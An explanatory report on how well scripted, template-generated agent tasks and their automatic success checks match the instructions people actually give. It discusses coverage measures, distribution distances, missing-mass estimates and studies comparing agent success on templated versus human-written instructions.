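# How well scripted tasks cover the instructions people actually give

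## Scripted tasks and the instructions people give

An AI agent is a program that acts on instructions, for example by steering a simulated robot around a house, tapping through the apps on a phone or editing the files of a software project. Developers often train and test agents on scripted tasks, for which a researcher or a program has written both the instruction and a success check in advance. The success check is code that tests whether the agent did what the instruction asked, so no person has to watch. The instruction doesn't have to describe something that anyone wants done. People who later use the agent ask for things they do want, and they judge the results themselves.

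### The parts of a scripted task

A scripted task starts from a goal, which is a state of the world that the agent should bring about, such as an apple lying on a table. A program puts the goal into words by filling the slots in a sentence template, such as "Move an [object] to the [receptacle]", with values like "apple" and "brown table". The task also needs a starting state (which house, and where the apple is at first) and a success check.

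These parts have to agree with one another. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the minimum condition. Write E₀ for the starting state, E* for a reference state in which the task is complete, and R for the check. Then R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1, meaning that the check must fail before the agent acts and pass in the reference state. This rules out tasks that are already complete at the start, but it does not guarantee that R matches the instruction. If the instruction is to put an apple on an empty table, a check that passes when any object lands there meets the condition, but it would also pass for a banana. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that stress-tests the checks against the instructions and repairs them.

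Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, show the whole procedure at scale. They wanted a language model to control a simulated household robot, and for that they built a task generator that produced 150,000 training instructions, plus 1,000 tasks for testing. Each of its templates begins with a goal condition in formal logic:

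∃x: is_type(x, OBJECT) and on_top(x, RECEPTACLE)

One goal condition is that some x of type OBJECT is on top of RECEPTACLE. Constraints on the slots keep the result sensible. For example, OBJECT has to be something the robot can pick up. Each goal condition has 11 phrasings, all with the same slots and meaning.

To make one task, the generator picks a template at random and draws values that the constraints allow, say an apple and the brown table. It then looks for a house that contains every piece of furniture the instruction mentions, and scatters objects around it, making sure that an apple is among them. Finally a planner, a search program with full knowledge of the scene, tries to solve the task. If the planner runs out of time or needs more than 32 steps, the generator throws the task away. (A step here is a large one: "go to the brown table" counts as one, and so does "pick up the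 apple".)

While the robot acts, the same machinery pays out a reward r at every step:

r = 10 × success + 5 × subgoal − 0.1 × invalid − 0.01

Each word equals 1 if the event it names happened at that step and 0 otherwise. Picking up the right apple, a subgoal, adds 4.99. Trying to grab an apple that is out of reach subtracts 0.11, and the final 0.01 is a small penalty for taking time.

The training instructions refer only to things that the house contains and ask only for what the planner can achieve, so the agent gets no practice with a person who asks for milk when there is none. The 11 phrasings are also limited to those the template writers thought of. Later generators allow more varied wording. *Embodied-Reasoner* (2025) fills a template of the form "pick up A and put it in B" with a keychain and a desk, then has a language model rewrite the sentence in several human-sounding styles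 while keeping the same goal. One of the rewrites begins "I can not find my keychain".

### Why researchers script tasks

Researchers script tasks mainly to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error and every attempt has to be scored. Szot and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps with at most 32 steps per attempt, or more than six million attempts, which is too many for human judges to score. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) takes the same approach to web browsing. A language model writes each task as a sentence plus a validation program, which returns yes or no at the end of the attempt without manual annotation.

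Scripted tasks are also repeatable. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) built *AndroidWorld* from 116 task templates across 20 phone apps. Their software fills in the templates with random values and checks the results by inspecting the state of the device. Before each task, it sets the phone's clock to 15:34 on 15 October 2023, so that "tomorrow" means the same day for every agent. They considered human judging but concluded that it scales poorly.

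*ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports generating 1,040 task environments for 80 dollars in model provider fees, or under eight cents each, where a person would need hours to build one. That figure covers only generation and doesn't show whether the tasks are any good. *AutoGym* (2026) still describes environments with checkable rewards as expensive to build and static once built, and finds that tasks a language model writes in a single pass often have convoluted wording but little real difficulty. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games, researchers must write the checks manually but can reuse them at scale. Where no check was practical, the team had people watch videos of the agent, which cost more but worked for a broader variety of tasks.

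Developers now produce scripted tasks on a large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its own model, calls tasks "the fundamental fuel for agent learning" and describes training the model to write its own, with rewards for difficulty and correctness. Neither reward measures whether anyone would ever make the request. DeepSeek also reconstructs tasks from real work, using failures that employees report and coding sessions of employees and outside partners. It is unclear how closely these people's habits resemble everyone else's.

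### A request beside a template

Rawles and colleagues open their paper with an example of a task for a phone agent: "Send a text message to Jane confirming I'll be there." The nearest template in the paper is "Send a text message to [phone number] with message: [message]". Its check searches the phone's message database for that text and number.

Both involve sending a text, but the template specifies the number and the exact words, while the request specifies neither. The agent has to find Jane among the contacts and write the message itself. "See you there!" and "Yes, I'm coming" would both be acceptable, but not if sent to the wrong Jane. A check that compares strings would need a good deal of extra work to grade this request.

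People's instructions can differ from scripted tasks in their wording, their standard of success, and their goals. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) criticize ALFRED, a well-known set of household tasks, for having only seven kinds of goal (such as "pick & place"), and doubt that these represent what a person would ask of a robot. The test environment can also limit which goals are included. *MyPCBench* (2026) started with 2,749 use cases from the online community around an agent called OpenClaw and ended up with 184 tasks. It excluded near-duplicates, requests that needed an app outside the 17 it hosted, and requests that cannot run inside a sealed virtual machine, including ones as ordinary as "call my mom".

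Coding tasks have a version of the same problem. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding tasks, takes its instructions from problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and runs tests to check the agent's repair. The tasks don't use templates, but they are still scripted because the text and the check are both fixed in advance. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) labelled 14,603 code-related sessions from a coding agent's traffic and found a broad mix of activities, whereas SWE-bench was concentrated much more heavily on fixing bugs.

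Scripted tasks and real requests can be worded differently even when the goal is the same. de Vries and colleagues quote a participant in a restaurant-booking study who wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", and they remark that most people would just say "Chinese restaurant". For coding, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, give "this crashes on empty input—fix it" as an example of what a user might type. A GitHub report of the same problem might include steps to reproduce it, system details and the correct behaviour. Requests that did little more than state the problem made up 88% of the real prompts they examined and 7% of the benchmark's. When they rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real prompts, the success rate of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Casual style alone had only small effects, so most of the drop seems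 to come from the information people leave out.

The household robot of Szot and colleagues shows a steeper drop. It completed 99% of tasks with training instructions and 92% when the researchers reordered the nouns and swapped the verbs for synonyms. Success fell to 26% when the instruction described an object by its looks ("the round red fruit") and to 34% when it only implied the object, as a loose screw implies a screwdriver. Models have improved a great deal since 2023 and these numbers are of historical interest, but the way the researchers made the test is still relevant. The sentences about round red fruit also come from templates, so the 26% measures performance on one kind of departure from the training instructions, chosen by the researchers, and people may depart from them in other ways.

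A check for whether a task is done can pass work that is incomplete or reject work that is correct. Shi and colleagues point to applications that implement every operation the tests cover but lack the buttons a user would need to reach them, so the agent passes but the user still cannot do their work. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on phone agents, notes that a rigid check in AndroidWorld can fail an agent that took a valid alternative route. Better programming would fix some of these errors, but for some requests it is hard to imagine what the program would be. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) note that code can answer "Who won this game of Go?" by counting stones. They had no idea how to write a check for "What are you looking at?", where the answer depends on who is speaking, what is in the room and whether the speaker is joking. Even "lift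 the [object]" requires the programmer to decide how high is high enough.

### Natural, elicited and logged instructions

Comparing scripted tasks with what people ask for requires a collection of real requests, and the available collections differ in quality. The ideal collection would contain natural instructions, which people give in their own words because they want something done. Researchers seldom observe these directly, so they use substitutes.

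One substitute is to ask people to write instructions, which are then called elicited instructions. For *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024), participants looked at 66 household scenarios, such as setting a table, and wrote what they would tell a robot in each. The researchers collected 280 distinct instructions. Participants worded these themselves, but for goals that the experimenters had chosen.

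The best evidence that a gap between scripted tasks and real instructions can be a serious flaw comes from a case that de Vries and colleagues describe, about questions on photographs. For one large dataset, sighted crowdworkers were shown a picture and told to ask something that would stump a smart robot, although part of the motivation for the work was to help blind people. A later project collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% of them required reading text in the image. Models of the time struggled with these questions, especially the ones that required reading text. People wrote the questions in both sets, so it is clearly not enough to describe a test set as "written by humans".

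The other substitute is to log the instructions people give to deployed systems as they use them. In 2020, de Vries and colleagues wrote that such logs were rarely public because of privacy and commercial value. *K-Bench* (2026) recounts that two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, have since appeared, each with on the order of a million chatbot conversations, followed by smaller sets of agent sessions.

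Logs come closest to natural instructions, though they need cleaning. Kim and colleagues began with more than 6,000 coding sessions, kept the first request of each, and removed small talk, text from other tools and pasted output from language models, which left 718 usable prompts. People also adapt to the system they are using. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports that participants gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. If users of deployed systems do the same, logs will under-represent the requests they have given up making. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) finds that public collections of coding sessions do not represent each other, and concludes that a benchmark must state whose interactions it represents.

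### From a score to a forecast

To predict how well an agent that passes 90% of its scripted tasks will do with people, we would also need to know what share of people's requests are of a kind the tasks include, how far success falls when people choose the words, and how often the person who asked would agree with the check. A single score provides none of these measurements, and a study that makes one of them usually does not make the others.

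The evidence comes from several kinds of study. Some researchers calculate how much a task set overlaps with a collection of human requests. Others test the same models on scripted and human instructions. *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025), for example, gives models both synthetic and human-written directions for a spatial reasoning task. Researchers also rewrite scripted instructions to resemble human ones, ask people to judge what an agent did, survey people or pay them to say what they want, and compare scripted tasks with logs of real use.

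## What coverage means and how it is calculated

Coverage can mean several things, and a set of scripted tasks may do well by one measure and badly by another. Presence coverage is the share of human requests, or of request types, for which the set contains at least one matching task. Frequency alignment is how closely the proportions of task types in the set match those among human requests. Both measures require a reference distribution, which is a collection of human requests with their frequencies. Coverage inside the environment is the share of the environment's parts, such as the functions an agent can call, that the tasks make the agent use, so it can be calculated without any human requests.

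A log represents only the users it came from. *RealClawBench* (2026) compares agent benchmarks with 76,155 OpenClaw sessions, so it describes its result as alignment with one deployed population, not as universal realism.

### A worked example

Suppose that people's requests to an assistant fall into four types, and that the scripted set has tasks for only two of them.

| Type | Share of people's requests | Share of scripted tasks | Success on scripted tasks |
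|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0.6 |
| C | 20% | 0% | unknown |
| D | 10% | 0% | unknown |

Half the request types have a scripted task, and those types account for 70% of requests. Presence coverage is therefore 50% if we count types and 70% if we count requests, so anyone who reports "coverage" needs to state which they counted.

The usual measure of frequency alignment is the total variation distance. Write pᵢ for the share of type i among people's requests and qᵢ for its share among scripted tasks. Then

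TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3

The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the sets have no type in common. A value of 0.3 means that 30% of the scripted tasks would have to change type, here from A to C or D, for the proportions to match.

The agent's score on the scripted set is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. To forecast its success with people, one replaces the scripted shares with people's shares, a step called reweighting. Types A and B then contribute 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. Nobody has tested the agent on C and D, which make up the other 30% of requests. If it fails all of those, its success on people's requests is 0.54, and if it completes all of them, 0.84. In general, with sᵢ for the success rate on type i and both sums running over the types that the scripted set includes,

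lower bound = Σ pᵢsᵢ
upper bound = lower bound + (1 − Σ pᵢ)

The range is exactly as wide as the share of requests that the set misses. Adding another thousand tasks of types A and B would make the two success rates more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range.

Dividing 0.54 by 0.7 gives 0.77, which is the expected success on requests of types A and B only. Using this figure as the forecast for all requests assumes that types C and D are about as hard as A and B. There is some reason to doubt this, because task writers tend to leave out requests that are difficult to set up or check, and these may well be difficult for the agent too.

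Reweighting also makes the forecast noisier, because it gives more weight to a few results when a common request type has few scripted tasks. If the scripted set has 100 tasks, only 30 are of type B, and a success rate of 0.6 on 30 tasks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### Whether success within a type carries over

The bounds of 0.54 and 0.84 hold only if the agent succeeds as often on people's requests of type A as on the scripted tasks of type A, and likewise for type B.

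Suppose type A is sending text messages. The scripted tasks always include a phone number and the exact words to send, but half of the people who want a text sent leave out one or the other. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with complete instructions and 50% of the time without, its success rate on people's type A requests is 0.7. The range for all requests becomes 0.46 to 0.76, so the agent could do worse than 0.54, which looked like a guaranteed minimum. Changes of this size are plausible, since new wording reduced the success rate of Szot and colleagues' household robot by considerably more.

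One way to repair the calculation is to make wording part of the type. Type A then splits into complete and incomplete requests for a text message, each making up 20% of people's requests, and the scripted set has tasks only for the complete ones. Presence coverage by requests drops from 70% to 50%, and the range widens to 0.36 to 0.86. The wider range is justified because the agent's success on incomplete requests was unknown. Without any assumption about how scripted results carry over, the range would be 0 to 1.

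### Coverage inside the environment

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, report nearly complete coverage inside the environment. They wanted training data for agents that work by calling functions, such as a function that displays the shopping cart in a food-delivery app or one that removes an item from it. One language model invented 65 apps with 1,062 functions among them, and another wrote tasks from the functions' specifications. The task generator counted how often each function had come up and favoured those that had come up least. In total, 1,058 functions (99.6%) appeared in at least one successful run and 996 (93.8%) in at least five.

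This process used no requests from real people. The percentages are shares of a list of functions that a model invented, and the preference for rarely used functions works against frequency alignment, since people presumably need some functions much more often than others. A model rewrote the tasks into shorter requests meant to reflect what users need, but a model also judged the rewrites. Lee and colleagues say that 57% of the generated tasks involve a single app and that real tasks probably have a similar skew, but they provide no log of real requests to support this comparison.

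Coverage of this kind can reach 100% even when some types of request have no scripted task. Suppose the assistant in the worked example runs a food-delivery app, where type A is "replace everything over $20 in my cart with something cheaper" and type C is "swap anything with nuts for something my daughter can eat". Both need the functions that search the menu, read the cart and change it. A few tasks of types A and B could then use every function in the app, while C and D still had no scripted task. Requests that the app has no function for don't lower the percentage either, because it counts only the functions that exist.

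This kind of coverage is still useful for training. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues held the number of training runs at 3,524 and spread them over more and more domains, such as finance and travel. Success on two benchmarks with unfamiliar apps rose from 62.5% with three domains to 67.7% with twelve. Both benchmarks use scripted tasks, however, so the experiment shows only that breadth helps an agent generalize from some scripted tasks to others.

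Counting functions one at a time also misses how they combine. Ten functions allow ten million sequences of seven calls, most of them senseless. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore define coverage by the order in which each task's reference solution uses tools. They first generate plausible sequences, then have a language model write a customer-service task around each one. Their tasks require more than twice as many distinct tool combinations as the benchmark they extend. They deliberately ignore what they call "superficial linguistic variation" in the instructions. They want tasks to reflect common patterns of tool use, but a language model's judgment of which sequences are plausible doesn't measure how often people need them.

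### Precision and recall

Very different mismatches can produce the same total variation distance. Suppose 70% of the tasks in another scripted set follow people's proportions exactly (28% A, 21% B, 14% C and 7% D) and the other 30% are of a type E that nobody asks for. This set's distance from people's requests is also 0.3, but it includes every type of task people ask for, so reweighting gives a single forecast, whereas the original set leaves a range 0.30 wide.

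Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, worked out a pair of measures that distinguish such cases. Their subject was image generators, which can fail by producing bad pictures or by producing good pictures of only a few kinds. Applied to scripted tasks, precision is roughly how much of the scripted set resembles people's requests, and recall is how much of people's requests the scripted set can match. For any positive number λ,

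precision α(λ) = Σ min(λpᵢ, qᵢ)
recall β(λ) = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ/λ)

The result is a curve because when a type occurs in both sets at different rates, the mismatch can be described in two ways. Type A makes up 40% of requests and 70% of scripted tasks, so the scripted set has either too many tasks of type A or too few of everything else. Varying λ changes how much of the mismatch counts against precision and how much against recall. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 − TV, which is 0.7 here. At λ = 1.75, precision reaches 1 and recall falls to 0.57, because at most 57% of people's requests could be selected with the same 70/30 mix as the scripted set.

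The highest recall on the curve equals presence coverage by requests, which is 0.7 for the original set and 1 for the set with the useless type E. The highest precision is 1 for the original set and 0.7 for the set with type E.

A weakness of these maximum values is that they depend only on which types occur, not on how often. Adding a single task of type C would raise the highest recall of the original set from 0.7 to 0.9, although one task is little evidence of how the agent handles a fifth of all requests.

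Related measures use distances between individual items instead of a list of types. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) estimates the region each set occupies and counts how many items of one set fall inside the other's region. This method is also sensitive to outliers, because a single one can make a region much too large. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes an alternative that draws a ball around each real item and reports the share of real items with at least one generated item in their ball. If requests are the real items and scripted tasks are the generated ones, this amounts to presence coverage without types. The ratio in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) shows where the gaps are. It is near 2 where generated items are lacking and near 0 where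 they have no real counterpart. Types C and D would both have a ratio of 2.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Another method is to compare the texts directly, using the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). Researchers label equal numbers of scripted and human instructions by origin, shuffle them and set some aside. They train a classifier on the rest, then have it guess the origin of the held-out instructions. If both sets come from the same distribution, its accuracy should stay near one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out instructions. For 100 instructions the standard deviation is 0.05, so an accuracy above about 0.58 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

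For sets of equal size, the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance. In the worked example, a classifier that knew only the type of each instruction could therefore be right at most 65% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test, a classifier with that accuracy would detect the difference about 92% of the time with 100 held-out instructions, but only about 44% of the time with 25. In their own experiments, a small neural network tested on between 138 and 394 held-out conference papers distinguished every pair of research fields they tried in every trial.

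Small samples limit classifier tests when a benchmark has only a hundred or so tasks. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers these tests unsuitable for small data sets because part of the data is needed for training. Plain accuracy also ignores how confident the classifier is, which makes the result noisier, as *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) points out.

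With instructions, though, the bigger worry is that the classifier will separate the two sets too easily. Sajjadi and colleagues warn that an image classifier may achieve high accuracy from one trivial difference, such as barely visible artifacts. Instructions from a template might all start with a capitalized verb and end in a full stop, and a classifier could then approach 100% accuracy even if the goals in the two sets were identical. High accuracy therefore shows that the sets differ, but it doesn't show that the scripted set has missed anything important. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend examining the examples the classifier labels with the most confidence and the features it relies on. If it relies on punctuation, researchers can remove the punctuation and retrain the classifier.

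### Request types that nobody has logged

The log of human requests is itself only a sample, and people will ask for things that aren't in it. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the problem of estimating how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate, in the form given in *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011), is

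probability that the next request is of an unseen type ≈ N₁/n

where N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once and n is the number of requests logged. If a log of 1,000 requests contains 120 types that occur once, about 12% of future requests will be of types that aren't in the log.

If we remove each request from the log in turn and look for its type among the other 999, we will find it unless that type occurs only once in the full log. The search therefore fails for 120 of the 1,000 requests.

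Developers need this estimate if they wrote one scripted task for every type of request in the log. Comparing the tasks with that same log will show 100% coverage, and N₁/n estimates the share of requests the tasks still miss. If they wrote the tasks without looking at the log, the share of logged requests the tasks cover is already a fair estimate of coverage, and they don't need to adjust it for new types.

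*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which for 1,000 requests means a typical error of at most roughly 2.5 percentage points. An error of that size matters much more if the true value is 1% than if it is 12%. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) explains that the error relative to the true value may not shrink to zero, even as the data grows, unless the frequencies of rare types fall off in a sufficiently regular way.

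The formula also assumes that requests are independent draws from one population. This assumption fails when one user sends fifty versions of the same request, or when the log covers last year's users but the estimate is for next year's. The estimate cannot include requests that users have given up making.

### How the choice of types changes the result

Almost every number so far depends on what someone decided to count as one type. If we merge A with C and B with D in the worked example, people's requests split 60/40 and the scripted tasks split 70/30. The distance drops from 0.3 to 0.1, presence coverage rises to 100%, and reweighting gives a single forecast of 0.78. The tasks and requests are the same as before, but merging them this way means assuming that C is as easy as A and D as easy as B.

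Splitting types into finer ones can raise the total variation distance but never lower it. If every request counts as its own type, the distance is 1, and N₁/n is also 1 because every type occurs once. A distance therefore means little without the list of types used to calculate it. Shi and colleagues compared SWE-bench tasks with real coding sessions using several such lists. For the technical domain of the work, the distance was 0.23 with broad categories and 0.53 with fine ones.

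Requests that fit no type can reasonably be either counted or dropped, and the choice also affects the distance. Nearly half of the coding sessions in that study had no label for the type of task. Shi and colleagues report a distance of 0.72 for broad task types, which is the value one gets by treating the unlabelled sessions as a category that SWE-bench lacks. If one drops them instead, programming makes up 53.1% of the remaining sessions and all of SWE-bench, and the distance is 0.47.

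A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the sessions. Random labelling mistakes tend to make two sets look more alike. If the model gave one in ten instructions a random type, the distance in the worked example would shrink from 0.3 to 0.27. Mistakes that depend on wording are a bigger problem because they can make two sets with the same goals look different. For example, a model might recognize a bug fix in a formal report but not in "this crashes, fix it". Presence coverage is especially sensitive to labelling mistakes, since mislabelling one scripted task as D would raise it from 70% to 80% of requests.

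Tasks with the same label can differ a lot, even when the label is correct. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) examined the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. They recorded how widely each change was spread over the code, how much it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mostly of bug fixes. In one benchmark of new features, the tasks modify existing functions without adding new ones, while in another, the agent has to restore at least 100 deleted lines.

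Shayanfar and colleagues also found that agents tended to succeed on changes that were less spread out and touched code that was less central. This matters for the assumption behind the bounds because an agent's success on "bug fixes" from one source may not carry over to those from another, even if the wording is the same.

Letting a computer form the groups still involves these decisions. Sajjadi and colleagues turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items get similar lists, and sorted the embeddings into 20 clusters. Because the clustering is partly random, they ran it several times and averaged the results. The number of clusters determines how fine the groups are, as the level of detail does in a taxonomy, and the embedding determines what counts as similar. "I can not find my keychain" and "pick up the keychain and put it in the desk" can express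 the same goal, but an embedding that reflects style might group the first with other complaints and the second with other commands. It seems sensible to repeat the calculation with several lists of types or embeddings and report how far the answers differ.

### Goals, wording and the standard of success

When an agent does worse with people than on its scripted tasks, the gap can come from goals, wording or the standard of success. Statisticians have a related problem when a model performs worse in a new hospital or a new year. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss between an old setting 0 and a new setting 1 into two parts:

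E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the loss, E₀ and E₁ are averages over the inputs in each setting, and Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) are the average losses on an input x in each setting. The part in brackets is the effect of different inputs, and the rest is the effect of different outcomes for the same inputs. An agent's input is the instruction, so differences in goals and wording both count in the bracketed part. If a person rejects work that the automatic check would pass, that difference counts in the rest.

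Researchers can separate the effect of goals from the effect of wording by changing one thing at a time. Suppose they write the missing tasks for types C and D, and the agent succeeds on 50% of the type C tasks and 40% of the type D tasks. They then replace the scripted wording with people's own, and finally they let the people who gave the instructions decide whether the agent succeeded. The last two success rates below are invented for illustration.

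| Goals | Wording | Standard of success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| scripted mix | scripted | automatic check | 0.81 |
| people's mix | scripted | automatic check | 0.68 |
| people's mix | people's | automatic check | 0.58 |
| people's mix | people's | the person who asked | 0.52 |

The change of goals accounts for 0.13 of the total gap of 0.29, wording for 0.10 and the standard of success for 0.06. These shares depend on the order of the steps. If people's wording lowers performance more on type D than on type A, changing the wording before the goals would give wording a smaller share. Researchers comparing such figures across studies have to check that the steps were in the same order.

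The method also needs cases that both settings share. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) has a separate term for inputs that were rare or absent in the original data, and notes that these may require new data. Types C and D are such inputs until someone writes tasks for them. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) states that its method doesn't work on raw text. One first has to reduce the text to embeddings or a few interpretable concepts, which raises the choice of types again.

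Few studies fill in more than two rows of such a table. For example, the drop that Kim and colleagues measured on rewritten benchmark tasks mostly estimates the effect of wording. For requests that no program can grade, such as "What are you looking at?", the third row can't be filled in, so studies can only measure the effects of wording and of the standard of success together.

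## Tests on held-out instructions written by people

A direct way to measure the effect of wording is to train an agent on templated instructions, then give it the same goals in sentences that people wrote and that never appeared in training. The environment and the success check stay the same. Write S(g, t) for the agent's success rate on goal g with the template's sentence, and S(g, h) for its success rate on that goal with people's sentences. Then

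wording gap = average over g of [S(g, t) − S(g, h)]

Because every goal appears in both sets of instructions, a goal that is hard to carry out lowers both success rates, so the difference between the rates reflects how the instructions are worded.

A small wording gap can mislead if the agent isn't using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model trained on camera images alone, without the instructions. It completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that did get the instructions. A model like that would have almost no wording gap, whatever people said to it. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models that had seemed robust to rewording carried on with the original task even when the researchers changed the target in the instruction. The test therefore needs scenes in which several tasks are possible. It also helps to know how well a person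 can follow the same instructions, since some will be ambiguous or wrong.

### What pretrained text encoders changed

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues ran an early version of this test at DeepMind, described in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020). They gave their agent a text encoder (the part that turns a sentence into numbers) from BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning typically learned their English from templates alone. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained the rest of the agent on templates.

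The agent worked in a simulated room. One task was "Find a [object]", with 80 possible object names and two objects to choose from. The other was "Put a [object] on the [bed or tray]", with three movable objects in the room, so a random placement is right one time in six.

Crowdworkers supplied the test sentences. For the finding task, 40 of them entered rooms containing a single object and wrote what they found. For the putting task, they saw one red object and a white bed or tray, and had to ask somebody to put the red thing on the white thing without mentioning the colours. Their sentences contained 557 distinct words for the finding task, compared with 82 in the templates, and 180 for the putting task, compared with 19. The putting sentences included "Keep the cup in atub" and, for a toy train, "Put the tractor on the bed".

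These are the success rates on the putting task:

| Text encoder | Template | Synonyms for both nouns | People's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Word pieces, no pretraining, typos in training | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| BERT, word vectors averaged | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT with an added attention layer | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERT with an added attention layer, typos in training | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
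| Human players | – | – | 0.69 |

BERT greatly improved results on synonyms but helped less with people's own sentences. The last big gain came from simulating typos during training, by replacing each character with one from a neighbouring key 1% of the time. An agent trained with this noise and with words split into pieces, but without pretraining, did better on people's sentences than the agent that averaged BERT's vectors. Spelling evidently accounted for some of the wording gap. The noise also improved results on synonyms, which contained no typos, so it probably kept the agent from relying too closely on the exact template text.

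Hill and colleagues concluded that their best agent was close to the maximum achievable score, because five people who played the same game with the same kind of instructions did no better on average. But the people may have failed on different sentences than the agent did. The way the sentences were collected also lowered the achievable score. Someone who saw only one movable object could write "Put a toy on the bed" and be clear, but the agent that later received the sentence had three objects to choose from.

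In the same year, *Unnatural Language Processing* (Marzoev, Madden and colleagues, 2020) proposed changing the sentence instead of the encoder. Its program finds the synthetic sentence closest to what the person wrote, as measured by sentence embeddings, and passes it to a model trained only on synthetic language. In several language-understanding domains, this approach matched or beat models trained on natural data. However, the program finds a closest synthetic sentence even when the synthetic language can't express the request.

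### Larger models on household and building tasks

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld*, tested a much larger model, EMMA, on simulated household tasks. EMMA is a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. It first imitated 15,247 demonstrations, then learned from corrections by a language model that worked through text versions of the same tasks. The same language model had written the instructions for the demonstrations by following examples such as "put a clean mug in coffeemachine". All thirty examples in the paper's sample prompt begin with "put".

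Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 134 unseen tasks, once with template instructions and once with instructions written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They plotted word frequencies in both sets and found that the workers used many verbs and object names that do not appear in the templates.

| Agent | Sees the room as | Template | People's sentences | Drop |
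|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | text | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| GPT-BUTLER | text | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| ReAct | text | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| BUTLER | text | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| EMMA | images | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| InstructBLIP | images | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| MiniGPT-4 | images | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | images | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| BLIP-2 | images | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

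The drops at the bottom of the table are small only because those agents' success rates were already low. EMMA's failure rate rose from 18% to 32%, though Yang and colleagues call its decline slight. Reflexion did best, but it gets several attempts at a task and reflects on its failures between them, which a person who asks once may not allow.

On the two kinds of task that only involve moving objects, EMMA did as well or better with people's sentences than with scripted ones. On the four kinds that also require cleaning, heating, cooling or examining something under a lamp, it lost between 13 and 29 percentage points. These figures are rough because each kind has only about 22 tasks on average. The losses may be because people have many ways to say that a mug should be clean, and the agent has to recognize from their words that it must go to the sink.

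*From Templates to Natural Language* uses a small construction game as its test. Each instruction describes an arrangement of coloured screws, washers, nuts and bridges on an 8×8 grid, and a language model has to write a Python function that builds it. A simulator runs the function and compares the result with the target. Boards with repeated arrangements are called "regular", and the rest are called "simple". Every board has a template instruction and one written by a person, but the researchers tuned their models only on the template instructions.

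| Model | Boards | Template | People's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, tuned on simple boards | simple | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| CodeLlama-34B, tuned on simple boards | simple | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, tuned on regular boards | regular | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, tuned on regular boards | regular | 0.61 | 0.23 |
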